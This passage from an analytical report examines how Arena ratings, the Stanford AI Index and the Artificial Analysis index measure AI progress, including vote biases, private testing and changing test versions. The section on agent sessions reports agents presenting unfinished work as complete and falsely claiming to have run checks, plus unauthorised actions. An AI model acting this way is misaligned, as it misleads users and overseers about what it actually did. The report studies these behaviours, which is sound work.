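Artificial Analysis and Vals AI choose their own tests and weights, whereas Arena leaves both choices to visitors to its website, who ask whatever they like and decide which answer is better. The project began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and is now a company called Arena. By 22 November 2026, its text chat ranking covered 427 models and drew on 9.2 million votes.

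### From votes to ratings

Arena picks the two models for each vote at random and shows their names afterwards. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast once the names are visible don't count towards the ranking.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. Every AI model gets one number, and the difference between two models' numbers gives the expected win rate:

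chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's rating − B's rating) / 400))

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25. Ten to that power is 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 64%.

| Lead in points | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Arena chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. It uses the same S-curve as Epoch, with an opposing model in place of a benchmark, and compares models that never faced each other through the opponents they share. If A wins 64% of its votes against B, and B wins 64% against C, the predicted win rate for A against C is 76%. Real votes may not be this consistent, since A might be better at programming and C at poetry.

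A point on the Arena scale stands for a fixed change in the odds of winning a vote, while an ECI point has no such meaning. But the level of the ratings is as arbitrary as the ECI's. Arena adds 1,000 to make the numbers look like chess ratings and calls the conversion "purely cosmetic". OpenAI's o3 has a rating of 1,079 in an example published with LMArena's ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, and is more than 300 points higher on the main ranking.

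### The record since 2023

Arena reports that the average rating of the five leading text models rose from just over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500 less than three years later, or roughly 170 points a year. More than half of that rise does not reflect progress at the frontier. The first ranking covered nine small open models, one of which, Vicuna 13B, is now in 393rd place. It left out GPT-4, which was already public. Adding GPT-4 and other existing commercial models later raised the top ratings.

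Later values describe the frontier better. The 2025 values come from the news report *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5* and LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*. The October 2026 value comes from LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* (2026), and the other two come from Arena's own pages.

| Date | Highest-rated model | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | 1,437 |
| Autumn 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,451 |
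| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 1,506 |
| 22 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,517 |
| 22 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 |

The top rating rose by 76 points from autumn 2025 to November 2026. A model with that lead should win 61% of votes against the earlier top model. Nearly all of the rise came in two bursts. The top rating reached 1,503 by late April 2026 and gained only 3 more points by September.

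The autumn 2025 value also dates from shortly before Gemini 3 Pro's release in November. Starting the year a few weeks later gives a much smaller gain, as a comparison within a single ranking shows. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed older models by rank, without their ratings. The ratings of models ranked above and below them, taken from lists published between September and November, narrow each missing rating to a range.

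| Model | Date | Rank | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 307 | 1,280 to 1,305 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, first preview | November 2023 | 284 | 1,305 to 1,317 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 268 | 1,317 to 1,342 |
| GPT-4o, first version | May 2024 | 236 | 1,342 to 1,382 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 24 | 1,481 to 1,493 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 1 | 1,527 |

On this common scale, the best model of late 2026 leads the best model of November 2025 by 34 to 46 points and should win 55% to 57% of votes against it. Since GPT-4, the top rating has risen by 61 to 68 points a year, so each year's best model should win about 59% of votes against the previous year's. The top rating rose fastest from GPT-4o to Gemini 3 Pro, at 65 to 99 points a year.

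The formula also implies that GPT-4 would win about one vote in five against Gemini 4 Carbon, despite more than three and a half years of progress. Both models answer many prompts well, and voters then choose on taste.

Random error in the ratings is small by comparison. LLM Reference gives Gemini 4 Carbon a 95% interval of 1,518 to 1,537, based on 4,403 votes in its first days. Claude Opus 4.8, with 64,000 votes, has an interval less than 8 points wide. These intervals account only for random variation in the votes, not for changes in who votes or what people ask.

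### How the questions shape the gaps

Arena (2026) also calculates a text ranking from only the 3.1 million votes on prompts about software and IT. Gemini 4 Carbon still leads, but by 1 point instead of 7. Gemini 3 Pro drops from 24th place to 41st. Carbon's lead over Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model, is 197 points on software prompts, 11% less than its 222-point lead on all prompts.

Harder prompts usually separate models more. In November 2025 Arena introduced a ranking based on the most demanding 5.5% of prompts, and found sharper differences between models on those prompts. A looser category of hard prompts covers about a third of all prompts.

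The mix of prompts can change the measured gain even if the models stay the same. Suppose a new model wins half the votes against its predecessor on easy prompts and 70% on hard ones. If a third of prompts are hard, it wins 57% of votes overall and leads by 47 rating points. If half are hard, it wins 60% and leads by 70.

Arena itself changed the mix of prompts in 2026. In March it began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into votes between two models, and in May it started counting those votes. The prompts in these chats tend to be longer and harder and involve more coding. Arena warned that scores might shift slightly as it added the votes from earlier months.

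### Arena's adjustments to the votes

Voters tend to like long, neatly formatted answers. In August 2024, when the project's research group was called LMSYS, it introduced an adjustment for this. LMSYS (2024) measured the length of each answer and counted its headers, bold passages and lists. The adjusted model adds a term for these differences:

log odds that A wins = difference in ratings + style weight × difference in style

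The fit estimates the style weights and the ratings together from the votes. If longer answers win more often regardless of which model writes them, the style term accounts for that advantage and the ratings reflect what remains.

Arena found that the adjustment moved GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models, below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place. The adjusted ranking later became the default for text. However, the method can overcorrect. If a longer answer is better because it covers more, the adjustment removes part of that real advantage as well as the effect of padding.

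Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) documents later changes:

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | limits votes on heavily repeated prompts | removes about 10% of votes |
| July 2025 | removes chats in which the user tries to find out a model's name | removes less than 4% of votes |
| July 2025 | gives less weight to pairings that occur often | wider error margins and more ties |
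| September 2025 | removes votes from users with anomalous voting patterns | removes arbitrary votes |
| January 2026 | applies the filters more consistently | minimal changes in rank |
| May 2026 | counts votes from converted one-model chats | narrower error margins, slightly different scores |

In the converted chats, Arena found that voters also favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. Arena now estimates both biases and removes them, as it does for style. None of these changes seems large enough to have produced the long-run trend, but a few points matter when the gain over the last year is only 34 to 46 points.

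### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Companies can test unreleased models on Arena under codenames. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) argued that a few large companies could test many private variants and disclose only the results they liked. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. The researchers came from several universities, the research institute AI2 and the AI company Cohere, whose own models Arena ranks.

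The study also found unequal access to data. Google and OpenAI had received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data from Arena's battles, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. To measure how much this data helps, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data and tested them on Arena-Hard-Auto, an automated benchmark whose results correlate closely with Arena's. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 23.5% to 49.9%.

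A third complaint was that Arena had, by the study's count, stopped showing voters 205 of 243 models without an announcement. Old models connect the ratings of new models to earlier ratings, so comparisons across years become less reliable if old models are removed while the mix of prompts is changing.

Arena responded that the study contained factual errors and that companies can't simply publish the best score from their tests. Only released models appear in the public ranking. Arena also argues that companies test many variants before a release anyway, and that testing them on its site gives the public a say in which ones they release.

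This answers part of the criticism. If a company tested 27 equally good variants, each with as many votes as Gemini 4 Carbon had at first, chance alone would put the highest-scoring one about 10 points above its true level. New votes after release would gradually remove that advantage. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the scores of models tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

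Fresh votes don't remove the advantage of picking the variant that Arena's voters really do like best. Meta, for example, entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised for human preference, then released a different one. Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, and Arena changed its own rules in response (Willison, 2025). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said in an interview quoted by Willison (2025) that his team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version that could rank near the top.

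In the example published with Arena's ranking code, the customised Maverick is 11 points behind a March 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o. The public Maverick now ranks 260th, about 100 to 120 points behind ChatGPT-4o's autumn 2025 rating. Tuning for voters may therefore have added around 100 points to Maverick's rating, equal to about a year and a half of frontier progress at the long-run rate. This estimate is rough because the two rankings use different votes and may treat style differently.

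Arena also sells evaluations to the AI laboratories whose models it ranks and to other businesses. It shares some conversations with model developers.

### What voters can judge

A vote shows which answer someone preferred, which isn't always the correct one. This hardly matters for much everyday chat, because people who want a birthday poem or a friendlier email are the best judges of whether they got one. But a user who asks for a proof or a medical explanation often can't check it, and may judge it by how confident or well organised it looks. Arena has had to correct for biases caused by an answer's length, formatting and position on the screen, so votes depend on more than content. It has also developed an adjustment for sentiment, after noticing that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones.

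When voters can't tell which answer is better, the gap between two models' Arena ratings shrinks. Suppose a new model answers 80% of prompts better than its predecessor does. If voters could always tell, the new model would lead by 241 points. If they could tell half the time and guessed the other half, it would win 65% of votes and lead by 108 points. If they could tell only a quarter of the time, it would lead by 53. So as answers become harder to judge, ratings can level off even though models keep improving at the same pace.

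Something like this may be happening at the top of the text ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on the Epoch index, scoring more than 11 points above Claude Fable 5, but its Arena text rating is 1,502, compared with 1,504 for Fable 5 and 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

A more innocent explanation is that answers to everyday questions may already be about as good as they can be, in which case voters are right to see little difference. Votes alone can't settle which explanation is right, because win rates would be close to 50% under either. Software that learns from those votes can't settle it either. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) describes such a system, AutoEvals, which the company launched in July 2026. It ranks models using reward models, which are programs that predict which answer people would prefer, based on millions of past votes.

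### Ratings from agent sessions

Since June 2026 Arena has also rated models as agents, which use tools to carry out longer tasks such as writing software, researching a question or producing a document. There is no second answer to compare. Arena assigns a model to each session at random and records how the work goes. Arena started with five signals:

- whether the user marks the task as a success
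- whether the user's praise outnumbers complaints
- whether the agent fixes a mistake when the user points it out
- how quickly the agent recovers from a failed command
- whether the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist

Random assignment matters because people might otherwise save their hardest jobs for the strongest model, which would make it look worse.

At first Arena reported each model's "net improvement" over a randomly chosen model in the ranking. On 13 August, Arena (2026) put Claude Opus 5 at +12.19%. This score can't show growth over time, because the baseline rises as better models join the ranking. If every model improved by the same amount, no score would change. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight.

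The agent rankings now use four-digit scores that look like the text ratings. On 22 November, the order in Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) was very different from the order in text chat:

| Model | Text rating | Coding Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,502 | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | 1,507 | 1,315 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | 1,291 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,502 | 1,263 |

Fable 5.2 is 224 points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the Coding Index and level with it in text chat. Users notice the newer model's improvement when they give it a long job, but not when they read two short answers side by side. The 224 points can't be converted into a win rate because they don't come from pairwise votes.

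Part of the gain may come from extra computation. A typical coding task costs $33 and takes an hour with Fable 5.2, compared with $17 and half an hour with Fable 5.1. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores higher than Fable 5.2 at completing tasks, 1,346 to 1,338. Fable 5.2 leads overall because of the other signals, such as praise from users and reliable use of the command line.

Arena has redefined two of the signals because they missed progress. The score for handling corrections originally counted only what happened after a user pointed out a mistake, so a model earned nothing for getting things right the first time. The newest models need fewer corrections, but this did not raise their scores. In September 2026, Arena changed the score to count every turn it can judge. In October it made a similar change to the command-line signal, which had counted only sessions in which something went wrong, and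 many models' scores shifted.

Ratings from agent sessions still depend on what users notice. Arena found that some agents present unfinished work as complete, which it calls bluffing. A user who doesn't spot the gap may approve the task and praise the result. In October 2026 Arena therefore added the Alignment Index to detect unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims that a task is done. Arena (2026) compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions and found that newer generations did better, though even frontier models sometimes claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

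## What the Stanford AI Index has recorded each year

Stanford University's yearly AI Index collects results from other organisations, including Arena's ratings and Epoch AI's benchmark data, and charts them one test at a time rather than computing a capability score.

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) produces the AI Index, which has followed the field since 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). In the ninth edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (April 2026), only one of the nine chapters is about technical performance, and the others cover subjects such as the economy, medicine and public opinion. Benchmark scores come from leaderboards, public repositories and companies' papers and announcements. The editors assume that company-reported scores are accurate, although they mention cases in which models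 did worse in independent tests.

### Scores as a share of human performance

One chart in the report comes close to putting different benchmarks on a common scale. For each benchmark and year, the editors divide the best model's score by a human score on the same test:

value on the chart = 100% × best model's score / human baseline

A value of 105% means the model scored 5% higher than people. The 2025 edition plotted eight benchmarks this way. The 2026 edition plots eleven (Stanford HAI, *Technical Performance*, 2026). The three additions are AIME (a mathematics competition), SWE-bench Verified, and OSWorld (in which AI agents operate a computer).

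Dividing by a human score makes gains look larger, especially when the human score is low. Computer science students complete about 72% of the OSWorld tasks. The best model's score rose from about 12% to 66.3%, a gain of 54 percentage points, but the chart divides these scores by the students' score and shows a rise from 17% to 92%, or 75 points.

Each line also has its own ceiling, because no model can score above 100% on the test itself. The highest possible value is 138% of the human baseline on OSWorld and 123% on GPQA, where experts scored 81.2%. A line may level off above the human baseline because models already answer nearly every question correctly.

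Lines for multiple-choice tests don't start from zero. The bank MUFG redrew the AI Index's 2025 chart with some values printed, as *AI Performance vs. Humans* (2025). It shows GPQA starting at 48% of the human baseline. Random guessing among four options would already score 31% of that baseline.

Whether AI appears to have overtaken people can depend on the choice of human baseline. For MMMU, a set of college-level questions that combine text and images, the 2025 edition used a human score of 82.6%. The 2026 edition used the best human expert's score, 88.6%. By February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 88.2%, 0.4 points below the new baseline but 5.6 points above the old one.

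The chart has also caused confusion about SWE-bench Verified. Stanford HAI's summary reports a rise from 60% to nearly 100% "of meeting the human baseline" in one year. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* repeated the percentages without the baseline, so they look like shares of problems solved. The best model in the report's ranking solved 76.8% of the problems.

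Even as a share of the human baseline, the 60% is hard to reconcile with the previous edition. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives the best score for 2024 as 71.7%. A human baseline can't exceed 100%, so that score must be at least 71.7% of the baseline. The two editions must therefore have used different results for 2024. If the human baseline is about 77%, starting from the 71.7% score would reduce the chart's gain for 2025 from 40 points to about 7.

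### Headline gains from 2023 to 2026

Each edition of the AI Index mainly covers the previous year. The 2023 edition described yearly gains on many established benchmarks as marginal. The 2024 edition reported that AI outperformed people on many tasks, but not on others such as competition mathematics and visual common sense. Researchers released MMMU, GPQA and SWE-bench during 2023, so the scores from that year could serve only as starting points.

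These three tests provided the headline gains of the 2025 edition. The 2026 edition has newer results for all of them, which allows a direct comparison:

| Benchmark | 2023 | 2024 | Latest in the 2026 edition | Gain in the 2025 edition | Gain since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 59.4% | 78.2% | 88.2% | 18.8 points | 10.0 points |
| GPQA | 38.8% | 87.7% | 93.0% | 48.9 points | 5.3 points |
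| SWE-bench | 4.4% | 71.7% | 76.8% | 67.3 points | 5.1 points |

The average gain on the three tests fell from 45 points to 7. The SWE-bench figure may understate progress because the 2026 ranking includes only results from one standard agent program. This makes the models easier to compare with each other but harder to compare with earlier scores.

The headline gains in the 2026 edition came mostly from other tests:

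| Benchmark | What it tests | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert-level questions | 8.8% (early 2025) | 38.3% (2025) |
| OSWorld | operating a computer | about 12% | 66.3% (2025) |
| GAIA | multistep questions for an assistant | about 20% (January 2025) | 74.5% (September 2025) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | work through a command line | 20% (February 2025) | 77.3% (early 2026) |
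| Cybench | hacking challenges | 15% (2024) | 93% (early 2026) |

Percentage points become harder to gain near the top of a test, so they are an unreliable measure of pace. The headline gains of tens of points in both editions don't establish that AI kept up a steady pace, and the sharp drop in gains on the same three tests doesn't establish that progress slowed. On MMMU, for example, the gain in points fell by almost half, but models eliminated about 46% of the remaining errors in each period.

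### Why new tests produce large gains

GPQA scores rose quickly and then levelled off within two years. The best model was 61 points short of a perfect score at the end of 2023 and only 12 points short a year later, which left much less room for gains in 2025. The logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which Epoch's equation uses, also rose more slowly, by 0.6 in 2025 compared with 2.4 in 2024. Leading reasoning models kept gaining about 14 points a year on the ECI during 2025, so the plateau probably reflects the limits of GPQA more than a slowdown in AI.

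Stanford HAI replaces many tests that have reached this stage. The 2025 edition had separate sections on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and on the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH. None has its own section in the 2026 edition, although MATH remains on the human-baseline chart. The MMLU section now covers MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten answer options per question. Scores are typically 16% to 33% lower than on the original, but the 15 best models already score at least 87%.

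The section on AI agents changed most. In 2025 it covered the benchmarks VisualAgentBench, RE-Bench and GAIA. Of these, only GAIA remains, and the section now also covers OSWorld, WebArena, MLE-bench, Cybench and τ-bench.

Test designers usually make new tests hard for current models, so the first scores are low and the next generation of models will probably improve on them quickly. Editors who choose the most striking results for their summary will tend to pick tests at this stage. The large gains are real, but they come from the tests on which AI was improving fastest at the time.

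Progress was much slower on some other benchmarks in the same report. On TaxEval, a set of more than 1,500 tax questions, the best score in early 2026 was 77.1%. The top 15 models were within about three points of each other, and they still included a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. On MortgageTax, which tests data extraction from tax certificates, the top 15 were within 3.5 points of each other and none reached 70%.

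The AI Index relies on other people's leaderboards, so AI can appear to have stopped improving on a benchmark that nobody has run on new models. For example, on Video-MMMU, which tests what a model learns from educational videos, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in second place with 65.8%, just behind a small 2025 model. The ranking included none of the leading models of 2025.

### The gap between the best model and its rivals

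The 2025 and 2026 editions both emphasise that leading models have become more alike. Most of the figures come from Arena ratings, which Stanford HAI converts into percentages:

| Gap | In the 2025 edition | In the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| First and tenth models | 11.9%, then 5.4% by early 2025 | not given |
| First and second models | 4.9% in 2023, then 0.7% in 2024 | not given |
| Best closed and best open-weight models | 8.0% in January 2024, then 1.7% in February 2025 | 0.5% in August 2024, then 3.4% in March 2026 |
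| Best American and best Chinese models | 9.3% in January 2024, then 1.7% in February 2025 | 0.4% in February 2025, then 2.7% in March 2026 |

Percentage gaps between Arena ratings mean little, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 and GLM-5, the best open-weight model, 1,454. The 49-point gap is 3.4% of GLM-5's rating. If Arena didn't add 1,000 to every rating, the same gap would be 11%. A 49-point lead means Claude Opus 4.6 should win 57% of votes against GLM-5, whatever number Arena adds.

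Differences in points show the convergence without this problem. In early 2025, the best models of the first- and fourth-place companies were 97 points apart. By March 2026 the gap was 22 points, with Anthropic at 1,503, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481. The first-place model should beat the fourth-place one in 53% of votes, down from 64% a year earlier. But most of the earlier gap lay between third and fourth place, as Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek were already within 23 points of each other.

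The two editions also give different ratings for February 2025. In the 2025 edition, the best American model leads the best Chinese one by 1,385 to 1,362. In the 2026 edition, which uses Arena's historical ratings as exported in March 2026, the lead is 1,405 to 1,400, and the leading American model is o1 instead of a Google model. By the newer figures, the gap widened from 5 points to 39 between February 2025 and March 2026. If the older figure is the starting point, it widened from 23 points.

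Gaps on ordinary benchmarks also narrowed, partly because of saturation. During 2024 the American lead over China fell from 17.5 to 0.3 points on MMLU and from 24.3 to 1.6 points on MATH. On MMMU, where models had more room to improve, the lead fell only from 13.5 to 8.1 points.

### The ranking of countries

Stanford HAI publishes one composite index, the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, but it ranks 36 countries rather than measuring AI capability. Stanford HAI plans to update it by the end of 2026. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) lists indicators such as journal articles, citations, conference papers, AI laws and mentions of AI in parliamentary proceedings. AI model production is also an indicator, but a country can rise in the ranking by publishing more research or passing more laws without building a better model.

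The similar names are easy to confuse. *AI Family Integration Index (AFII)* (2025), a paper on how ready countries are to accept AI as part of the family, includes a ranking that it calls the "Stanford AI Index" and describes as a measure of countries' AI development and readiness. The United States, China, the United Kingdom and India head the ranking, which gives only the order of the countries. Such a ranking can't show how fast models improve.

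### What a yearly compilation can show

The AI Index covers abilities that a single score for language models would hide or leave out. Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But in March 2026 the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, was right only about half the time, while people were right 90% of the time. In robotics, the best system completed 89.4% of short tasks on RLBench, where robots handle objects in a controlled simulation. In a 2025 competition, the winning team fully completed only 12.4% of longer household tasks in simulated homes.

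The report covers many tests but, unlike Epoch's model, doesn't estimate their relative difficulty, so it can't be used to tell whether 30 points on Humanity's Last Exam represent more or less progress than 54 points on OSWorld. Averaging the lines on the human-baseline chart wouldn't solve this, because the result would depend on which tests the editors included and whom they chose as the human comparison.

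Past editions also record what people knew at the time. ECI values for past years change with each refit, but the 2025 edition still lists 8.8% as the best score on Humanity's Last Exam and 2% as the share of FrontierMath problems that AI could solve. It also contains the judgement that the gap between open-weight and closed models had "nearly disappeared", though Stanford HAI reported a year later that the gap had reopened.

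## How new versions and saturated tests change the measured rate

Stanford's editors replace old tests between yearly editions, and Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI keep changing the tests in their composite indices. Each change can alter the measured rate of progress even if the models stay the same.

### How saturation slows a score

Under Epoch's equation, a model's expected score s rises with capability at a rate that depends on the score itself:

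gain in score per ECI point = α × s × (1 − s)

The product s(1 − s) is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.0475 at 95%. The same small improvement in a model therefore raises its score about five times less at 95% than at 50%. With a slope (α) of 0.08, like WeirdML's, the gains in percentage points are:

| Starting score | Gain from 1 ECI point | Gain from 14 ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 | 9 |
| 20% | 1.3 | 23 |
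| 50% | 2.0 | 25 |
| 80% | 1.3 | 12 |
| 95% | 0.4 | 3 |

Fourteen ECI points is about a year of progress at the recent pace of reasoning models. Scores on tests that start at 5% and 95% both rise slowly at first, but the lower score soon reaches the steep part of the curve, so it gains almost three times as much as the higher one over the year.

An average of several tests slows down in the same way. Suppose an index gives equal weight to ten tests with this slope, and the publisher replaces a test on which the best model scores 95% with one on which it scores 20%. The model's index score falls by 7.5 points. Over the following year, the new test adds 2.3 points to the top index score, where the old one would have added 0.3. The index rises 2 points a year faster, though AI is improving no faster than before.

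Keeping the old tests would also distort the measured rate. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so an index that never changed its tests would eventually stop showing progress.

### The versions of the Artificial Analysis index

The version history that Artificial Analysis publishes gives only dates for the versions before 2.1. From then on, it also lists the changes:

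| Version | In use | Added | Removed or replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.3 | January 2024 to February 2025 | | |
| 2.0 | February to August 2025 | | |
| 2.1 | 5 to 6 August 2025 | IFBench, AIME 2025 | MATH-500, AIME 2024 |
| 2.2 | August to September 2025 | AA-LCR | |
| 3.0 | September to December 2025 | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | |
| 4.0 | January to June 2026 | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 |
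| 4.1 | June to August 2026 | GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | IFBench and the older editions of the three upgraded tests |
| 4.1.1 | August to September 2026 | new graders | |
| 4.2 | from 4 September 2026 | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond |
| 4.3 | from 7 September 2026 | AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | τ³-Banking, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
| 4.3.1 and 4.3.2 | September to October 2026 | new judges, new rating method | |
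| 5.0 | October to November 2026 | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt |
| 5.0.1 | since November 2026 | corrected grading of CritPt v2 | |

None of the ten tests in version 3.0 is still in the index unchanged. Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench (programming problems) in January 2026. It then dropped IFBench (following instructions) in June, GPQA Diamond in September, and SciCode (scientific programming) and AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) in October. The company has replaced the terminal and customer-service tests twice. Humanity's Last Exam remains only as HLE-Diamond.

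The turnover of tests has sped up. Every test in version 4.0, from January, has also been removed or changed, and no part of the current index existed in its present form before September 2026.

Artificial Analysis most often cites saturation as its reason for changing the index. VentureBeat described version 4.0 as deliberately harder to score well on, which left room for future gains. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench because it no longer separated the leading models well enough, and in version 4.1 gave more weight to agentic tasks. In September, the company called GPQA Diamond saturated too, and added private tests to make it harder for developers to train for the index.

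### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, while version 4.1.1 of the index was still in use. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists the model at 61 points, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 5 fewer than Claude Fable 5.1.

The Korean journalist 서 (2026) reported in *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위* that OpenAI's Astra tied for fifth place among 202 models on the index. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said that Astra marked the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had called it a generational leap. A Reddit user asked how far anyone could trust the benchmark.

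The score mattered in South Korea because the government had used the index to assess entrants in its programme for a national AI model. Motif 3, from Motif Technologies, scored 47 on the index, the highest of the entrants, but was eliminated in the overall assessment amid a controversy over tuning models for benchmarks. Astra's result led to calls for the government to reconsider how it would use the index in the next round.

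By the time the article appeared, on 7 September, Artificial Analysis had already replaced version 4.1.1. Astra's position changed twice within days:

| Version | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra compared with Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | level | 5 points behind |
| 4.2 | 4 points ahead | in second place, behind Fable 5.1 |
| 4.3 | 6 points ahead | level, at 53 |

Scores that Artificial Analysis (2026) published for the two OpenAI models show where the 6 points came from:

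| Part of version 4.3 | Astra's gain over Sol | Weight | Points added to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, admitting ignorance | 41 percentage points | 5% | 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 19 percentage points | 10% | 1.9 |
| AA-Briefcase | about 90 Elo points | 15% | 0.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 9 percentage points | 5% | 0.4 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 4 percentage points | 10% | 0.4 |
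| GDP.pdf | 4 percentage points | 10% | 0.4 |

These add up to 5.9 points. Four of the six parts, worth 3.4 points, were not in version 4.1.1. The gains on AA-Omniscience would have been worth about 2 points in that version, but lower scores on other tests cancelled them out. One of these tests was GDPval-AA v2, which covers professional tasks from 44 occupations. Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower than Sol on it. The test had a weight of 20% in version 4.1.1 and 10% from version 4.2 on. Astra took an average of 24 steps on these tasks, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1.

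The dispute may have affected when Artificial Analysis released the changes, but the company is unlikely to have chosen the tests to fit Astra's reputation. It says it had been preparing version 5 for months and had held back updates to keep scores stable during major launches. The largest addition, AA-Briefcase, also didn't favour Astra, since Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 led on it.

Epoch had a different result from the start. Lee put Astra 4 ECI points above Sol and 2 above Fable 5.1.

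### New graders, time limits and private tests

Scores can change even when the list of tests doesn't. The new graders that Artificial Analysis introduced in August 2026 barely changed most models' scores, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. Some leading models also rose, with Claude Fable 5 going from 60 to 62 and GPT-5.6 Sol from 59 to 61, gains of at least one point each even allowing for rounding.

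Artificial Analysis can't keep the same graders indefinitely, because AI companies retire old models. It had to replace the grader for AA-Omniscience when Google withdrew a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the grader for GDPval-AA when Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

Raising technical limits also affects scores, because it helps models that work slowly but eventually succeed. Until September 2026, SciCode allowed a program 60 seconds to run, and slower programs failed even if they were correct. The limit is now 300 seconds. On Terminal-Bench Hard, a model had at most 100 rounds of looking at the screen and choosing its next step. The next edition allowed 250, and GDPval-AA made the same change.

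After Artificial Analysis changed how it prepared large page images, Astra's score on GDP.pdf fell from 33.2% to 31% and Sol's fell from 28.2% to 27%.

The cause of a score change isn't always clear. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 when version 5 of the index launched on 27 October, but 59 in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November. The company regraded every model on CritPt v2 in November, which could explain the extra point. GPT-6 Astra's score stayed at 57.

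Moving weight from public tests to private ones can lower a model's score if its developer trained it for the public ones. Private tests had 20% of the weight in version 4.1, 40% in 4.2, 45% in 4.3 and 60% in 5.0. If such training added 5 points to a model's score on every public test and nothing on the private ones, it would raise the model's total by 4 points under version 4.1 but by 2 under 5.0. If developers did more of this training each year, an index made up mostly of public tests would also overstate the growth rate.

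In January, VentureBeat reported the company's estimate that a score on the index has a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1%. The estimate comes from repeated runs on the same tests, so it doesn't account for these changes.

### Joining the versions into one series

The Decoder reported that the top score fell from 73 on version 3.0 to 50 on version 4.0. By September 2026, the top score was 53 on version 4.3. If scores from different versions were directly comparable, this would mean that AI capability fell by 20 points in nine months.

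Chain-linking can correct for this by using models that have scores on both the old and new versions. GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 with 50 points, and the example below assumes that the earlier 73 was also its score. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61 on version 4.0, according to lmlearning.cn, and 56 on version 4.1. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1 and 62 on version 4.1.1. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on version 4.1.1 and, according to Artificial Analysis, 51 on version 4.3.

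The calculation uses only gains within a version:

| Version | From | To | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | GPT-5.2, 50 | Claude Opus 4.8, 61 | +11 | 1.220 |
| 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.8, 56 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | +4 | 1.071 |
| 4.1.1 | Claude Fable 5, 62 | Claude Opus 5, 63 | +1 | 1.016 |
| 4.3 | Claude Opus 5, 51 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 53 | +2 | 1.039 |
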